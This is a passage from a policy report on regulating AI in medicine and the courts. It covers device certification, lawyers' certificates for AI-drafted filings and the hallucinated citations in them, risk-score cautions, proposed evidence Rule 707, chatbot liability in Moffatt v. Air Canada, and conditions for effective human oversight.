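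FDA has a longer record. Under its current agreement with the device industry, it aims to review most 510(k) applications within 90 days and most De Novo requests within 150. These goals exclude the time a company spends gathering evidence before it applies and answering FDA's questions afterwards. Even so, FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by early 2025, most of them for radiology. A large market can therefore exist under an authorisation requirement, at least for software that does one well-defined task.

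Claims about generative AI rest on much less evidence. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, which gave conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, predicts that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber is not simply arguing for fewer rules, but this is still a prediction from an organisation whose members would have to comply.

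The most serious objection to requiring certification is that it can leave people with something worse than the uncertified AI. The Swedish screening trial found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than with standard double reading. If a country that screens 100,000 women a year delayed an equally good system by a year, it would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening that year. Regulators may be too cautious because they could easily be blamed for certifying a harmful system, whereas nobody would see the women whose cancers were missed as victims of the rule.

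However, we know about the 1.4 extra cancers only because researchers ran a large trial, and a certification requirement can force companies to produce that kind of evidence. In the British eye-tracking study, by contrast, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they used it than when they read unaided. Before a trial, a hospital cannot tell which of these results it will get.

The objection is therefore stronger against banning all use before certification than against requiring evidence. A regulator can allow a promising system at a few hospitals, compare its results with those of current practice, and widen or withdraw permission accordingly. The amended AI Act allows some of this by extending pre-sale real-world testing to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Such trials still delay wider use, but they limit how many people are exposed to a bad system and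 give some patients early access to a good one. The case for early access is strongest where the current alternative is poor, as in a clinic with no specialist, provided that someone follows up with the patients and can stop the trial.

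## Requiring professionals to verify AI output and vouch for it

Even certified systems make mistakes, so many rules require professionals who use AI output to check it and vouch for it. The courts offer the best test of this approach, because lawyers' filings and judges' responses to them are mostly public.

### How a signature is supposed to work

A signature makes the signer personally liable for errors, which should make checking worthwhile. Suppose that checking a document costs *C* in time, that the document contains a serious error with probability *p*, that someone discovers the error with probability *d*, and that discovery costs the signer *L* in fines, lost work and reputation. If a check finds every error, it pays for the signer when

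*pdL* > *C*.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports error rates that help to estimate *p* for legal documents. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations that resulted. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models pointed to no real case or to a case with a different name. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one error at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

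The Oregon Court of Appeals has set dollar amounts for part of *L*. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* describes a lawyer whose brief contained at least 15 false citations and nine invented quotations. The court's fee schedule called for at least $16,500, which matches $500 for each citation and $1,000 for each quotation. The court reduced this to $10,000 because the lawyer had adopted new checking procedures.

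Fines of that size may not be enough on their own to make lawyers check citations. If a model gets 1.23% of citations wrong, the expected fine for an unchecked brief with 20 citations is about $123, even if the court catches every false one. Looking up 20 cases could easily cost more than that in a lawyer's time. The threat of losing a client or a licence probably matters more. Under the formula, a signer also has less incentive to check as AI improves, because *p* falls while *C* stays the same.

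AI may increase *C*. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints that people filed in US federal courts without a lawyer. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those that showed signs of AI use had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.98 before ChatGPT.

An AI certificate could increase *L* because falsely claiming to have checked the output would become a separate offence. But under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a document already certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a proper basis in law. A second certificate therefore adds little liability for American lawyers and works mainly as a reminder.

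In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that prompted the first AI certificates, a lawyer signed a document without reading the cases it cited. A colleague had used ChatGPT to research the document, which concerned a passenger's injury claim against an airline. At least six of the cases did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. When challenged, the lawyers filed what they said were copies of the cases, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

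### Court rules since Mata

*The New York Times* reported on the case on 27 May 2023. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* recounts that three days later Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued a standing order, a general instruction for all cases in his courtroom. Lawyers had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

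Other courts followed but took different approaches, as the next table shows. By November 2025, about 40 judges outside the bankruptcy courts had issued orders on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI*.

| Court | Position on AI in filings |
|---|---|
| Federal court, western North Carolina | Lawyers certify with each brief that they did not use AI, except AI built into standard research services |
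| Federal courts in Nebraska and Hawaii | Lawyers disclose AI use and certify that they verified the output |
| Judge Broderick, federal court in Manhattan | All parties, including those without a lawyer, disclose AI use and certify their filings |
| Florida state courts | Lawyers and people without a lawyer certify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate |
| Federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit | No special rule |
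| Illinois Supreme Court | Non-binding guidance that judges should not require disclosure |

Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* covers the North Carolina order and the Fifth Circuit's decision not to adopt a proposed rule. It also reports that Judge Fuentes withdrew an earlier order as unnecessary and slightly burdensome. Yeary (2026) describes Judge Broderick's rule, and National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) covers Nebraska, Hawaii and Illinois.

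Florida's rule took effect on 15 June 2026. Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the rule followed a "patchwork" of local orders and lets lower courts punish lawyers and self-represented people who cite bogus cases. The certificate covers every authority in a filing, so nobody has to decide what counts as using AI.

Rules that depend on whether someone used AI are harder to apply when almost everyone uses it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges could once have used disclosures to decide which filings deserved a closer look. If almost everyone discloses AI use, disclosures become another standing warning and no longer help judges make that choice.

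Exempting research services also exempts a known source of errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Certificates also differ in how much they cover. A lawyer can cite a real case and still misstate what the court decided. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a Texas proposal under which signers would also vouch that their quotations and descriptions of holdings are not fabricated. This would cover more of the errors that can change a case's outcome, but the signer would have to read each decision instead of just confirming that it exists.

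### Why the number of cases can't settle the question

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The total had been 1,455 on 17 May. With some exceptions, his database includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, so it leaves out mere allegations and false citations that nobody noticed. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes suspected cases.

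A rise in the number of known AI fabrications doesn't show that certificates have failed, because AI use and detection have grown too. For example, a certificate could halve the rate of fabrication while the number of known cases still doubled.

| | Before the certificate | After the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share with a fabricated citation | 2% | 1% |
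| Share of those that the court catches | 20% | 40% |
| Known cases | 40 | 80 |

The recent fall in new cases doesn't show that certificates have worked. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in ChatGPT's citations, but the newest model they tested dates from late 2025.

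Some of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of the additions were decisions made after 17 May. The other 180 or so would be older decisions that were added late, and the latest quarters probably have similar gaps.

*Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations* nevertheless concludes from the rising total that disclosure requirements "are not working". Individual failures are no better evidence, because an order can fail to stop one lawyer and still make many others more careful. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes a lawyer in southern Texas whose brief cited only one real case, although the court had a standing order against using AI without checking its output.

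A comparison of courts with and without a certificate requirement would help, but none seems to have been published. Florida would be a good place to make one, because some of its circuits already required certificates before June 2026, while others began only with the statewide rule. Researchers could see whether fabrications fell more in the second group after the statewide rule took effect.

Researchers would need to check a random sample of filings, because a new rule might also make judges look harder for false citations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of filings with false citations from 1% to 0.5%, they would need roughly 4,700 filings in each group.

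### Reminders, copies and automatic checks

Critics argue that certificates duplicate Rule 11. An article in National Law Review says they "change paperwork, not practice". *Between hype and fear* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026) explains why its author, a judge, has not issued an AI order, and argues that compulsory certificates don't necessarily make filings more reliable.

The objection is convincing for lawyers who know the risk and ignore it, but less so for people who represent themselves. Hicks reports that they account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database, and Liu and colleagues cite courts that found they were often unaware that AI can invent cases. They may first learn of the danger from a certificate that explains it. But the certificate won't help much if they can't look up the cases, and it exposes them to punishment for signing.

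The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a New York court that told parties to file a signed verification certificate with any document prepared using generative AI, and said it would strike documents filed without one. This penalty makes people more likely to sign, but a careless filer can sign without checking.

*Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations* proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite, and that court software reject any filing with a copy missing. It argues that an invented case has no text to file. But the lawyers in *Mata* did file invented texts. To catch these, the software would have to compare each copy with a trusted database, which would make the lawyer's copy unnecessary. Requiring copies might still help, because honest lawyers would discover the fake cases when they looked for the texts.

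Liu and colleagues tested whether AI can do the checking. They altered citations in old appeal briefs and added AI-written case summaries, then gave AI agents access to search tools. An agent built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one.

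About half of the excerpts from the altered briefs contained an error. Errors would be far rarer in real filings, so a larger share of the tools' flags would be false alarms. The tools could help a clerk decide what to examine, but a court that used them to reject filings automatically would turn away many sound ones.

### Written cautions beside risk scores

Courts also have to decide how far to rely on machine output in their own rulings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. But they may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons for the sentence.

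The court also required written cautions in any presentence report that contains a score. They tell the judge that:

- the company keeps its method secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs different factors
- the scores describe groups of offenders, not individuals
- some studies have asked whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- the program uses a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin.

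These cautions are more specific than "AI can make mistakes", but they are still standing warnings, the same for every defendant.

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested these cautions on 878 Americans with jury experience, who judged past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The cautions changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. They also didn't make people better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Simpler wording and information about the program's low accuracy made little difference.

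A stronger version, with feedback, payment for accuracy and prominent graphical warnings, did lead people to follow the program's advice less. But they mainly rejected advice that was closer to the truth, so their reliance became less appropriate. The participants were not judges, and a bail decision differs from a sentence. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that the Wisconsin cautions improve decisions.

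### Proposed Rule 707

A court can also refuse to hear machine output until someone shows it is reliable. In American federal courts, Rule 702 sets this condition for expert witnesses, including those who use AI, but it does not cover witnesses who are not experts. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. Jeffrey Bellin notes in a forthcoming article, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

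Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Under the committee's revised draft, anyone who offers AI output without an expert, where a human giving the same opinion would have to qualify as one, must show that the output:

1. will help the judge or jury
2. rests on sufficient facts or data
3. comes from reliable principles and methods
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

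The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as unbiased validation tests. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice so that it could prepare a challenge.

This rule would keep unreliable output from the jury, whereas the Wisconsin cautions rely on jurors to discount it. Its success would depend on whether judges could tell good validation evidence from bad. It could also exclude accurate output when a party can't afford an expert, much as a certification requirement can exclude a useful product.

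The rule is not in force and is unlikely to be adopted. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Furman reports that some commenters saw no problem yet, while many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the original term "machine-generated" was too broad, so the new draft refers to artificial intelligence instead.

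In May 2026, the committee decided to study the rule further rather than advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed at all, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

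### A company's responsibility for its chatbot

A lawyer who cites an invented case should have known to check, but customers are in a different position when a company's chatbot advises them about the company's rules. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot's answer linked to a page on the airline's website that correctly stated that the airline did not allow this.

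The airline refused the refund and argued that the passenger could have found the right information by following the link. Blanchard and colleagues note that the airline also tried to present the chatbot as a separate entity. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, rejected both arguments. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of its website was more reliable than another. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

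The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline had pointed to a correct page elsewhere, not to a warning that the chatbot might be wrong. But the decision makes the party best able to prevent an error pay for it. An airline can test its chatbot against its fare rules once, whereas thousands of customers would each have to check the answers separately. Experiments on source links also suggest that few customers would check.

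### What oversight needs besides a signature

The EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems once its postponed rules take effect. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can interpret and override the output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

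Awareness of over-reliance is the weakest part of this duty, because people in experiments have kept following bad advice after similar warnings. Whether an overseer catches errors probably depends more on practical conditions, such as having enough time. A doctor who must approve 60 AI-written prescriptions an hour has one minute for each, which may be enough to notice a wildly wrong dose but not to read the patient's history. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers said they had not checked citations because they lacked time. If an employer introduces AI to save time and then sets workloads as if checking took none, it is effectively choosing to let the output go unchecked.

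Competence means being able to recognise the AI's errors, not just holding a professional licence. The mammography experiment showed that even long experience does not guarantee this ability. Overseers may also lose skill if they stop doing the task themselves.

Authority to refuse must exist in practice as well as on paper. A caseworker may have a legal right to override a risk score but need a manager's approval and a written explanation, while accepting the score takes one click. That difference encourages the caseworker to accept it. An overseer who is blamed for wrongly overriding the AI, but not for wrongly following it, has the same incentive. An organisation could balance these incentives by asking people to give a short reason for either decision, although they may learn to paste in the same reason every time.

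Professionals who verify AI output also need access to independent sources. US court decisions are in the public domain, but no free collection of them is complete. Liu and colleagues report that commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. In their test, AI agents could not find 132 genuine citations in the main free database, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as false. A person limited to the same database could easily make the same mistake. In Canada, by contrast, a free public service covers all the country's courts, and one tribunal said that checking a case takes only "a simple search".

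A second overseer can help, but only by checking independently. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each misses half of the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss a quarter, but they still miss half if the second person simply trusts the first. Lawsuits also have a second check, because each side has reason to attack the other's citations. But Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi cancelled a civil trial and punished four lawyers after both sides cited fake cases.

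An organisation can't use signatures or rejection rates to tell whether overseers are really checking AI outputs. A rejection rate of 1% could mean that the AI is very accurate or that nobody is reading its outputs. A better test is to insert known errors among the real outputs and remove them before they can do harm. Airport security services similarly add images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans. If an overseer catches only 20 of 50 planted errors, their signature is much weaker evidence that an output is correct than it appears to be. The organisation should also count how many correct outputs the overseer rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.
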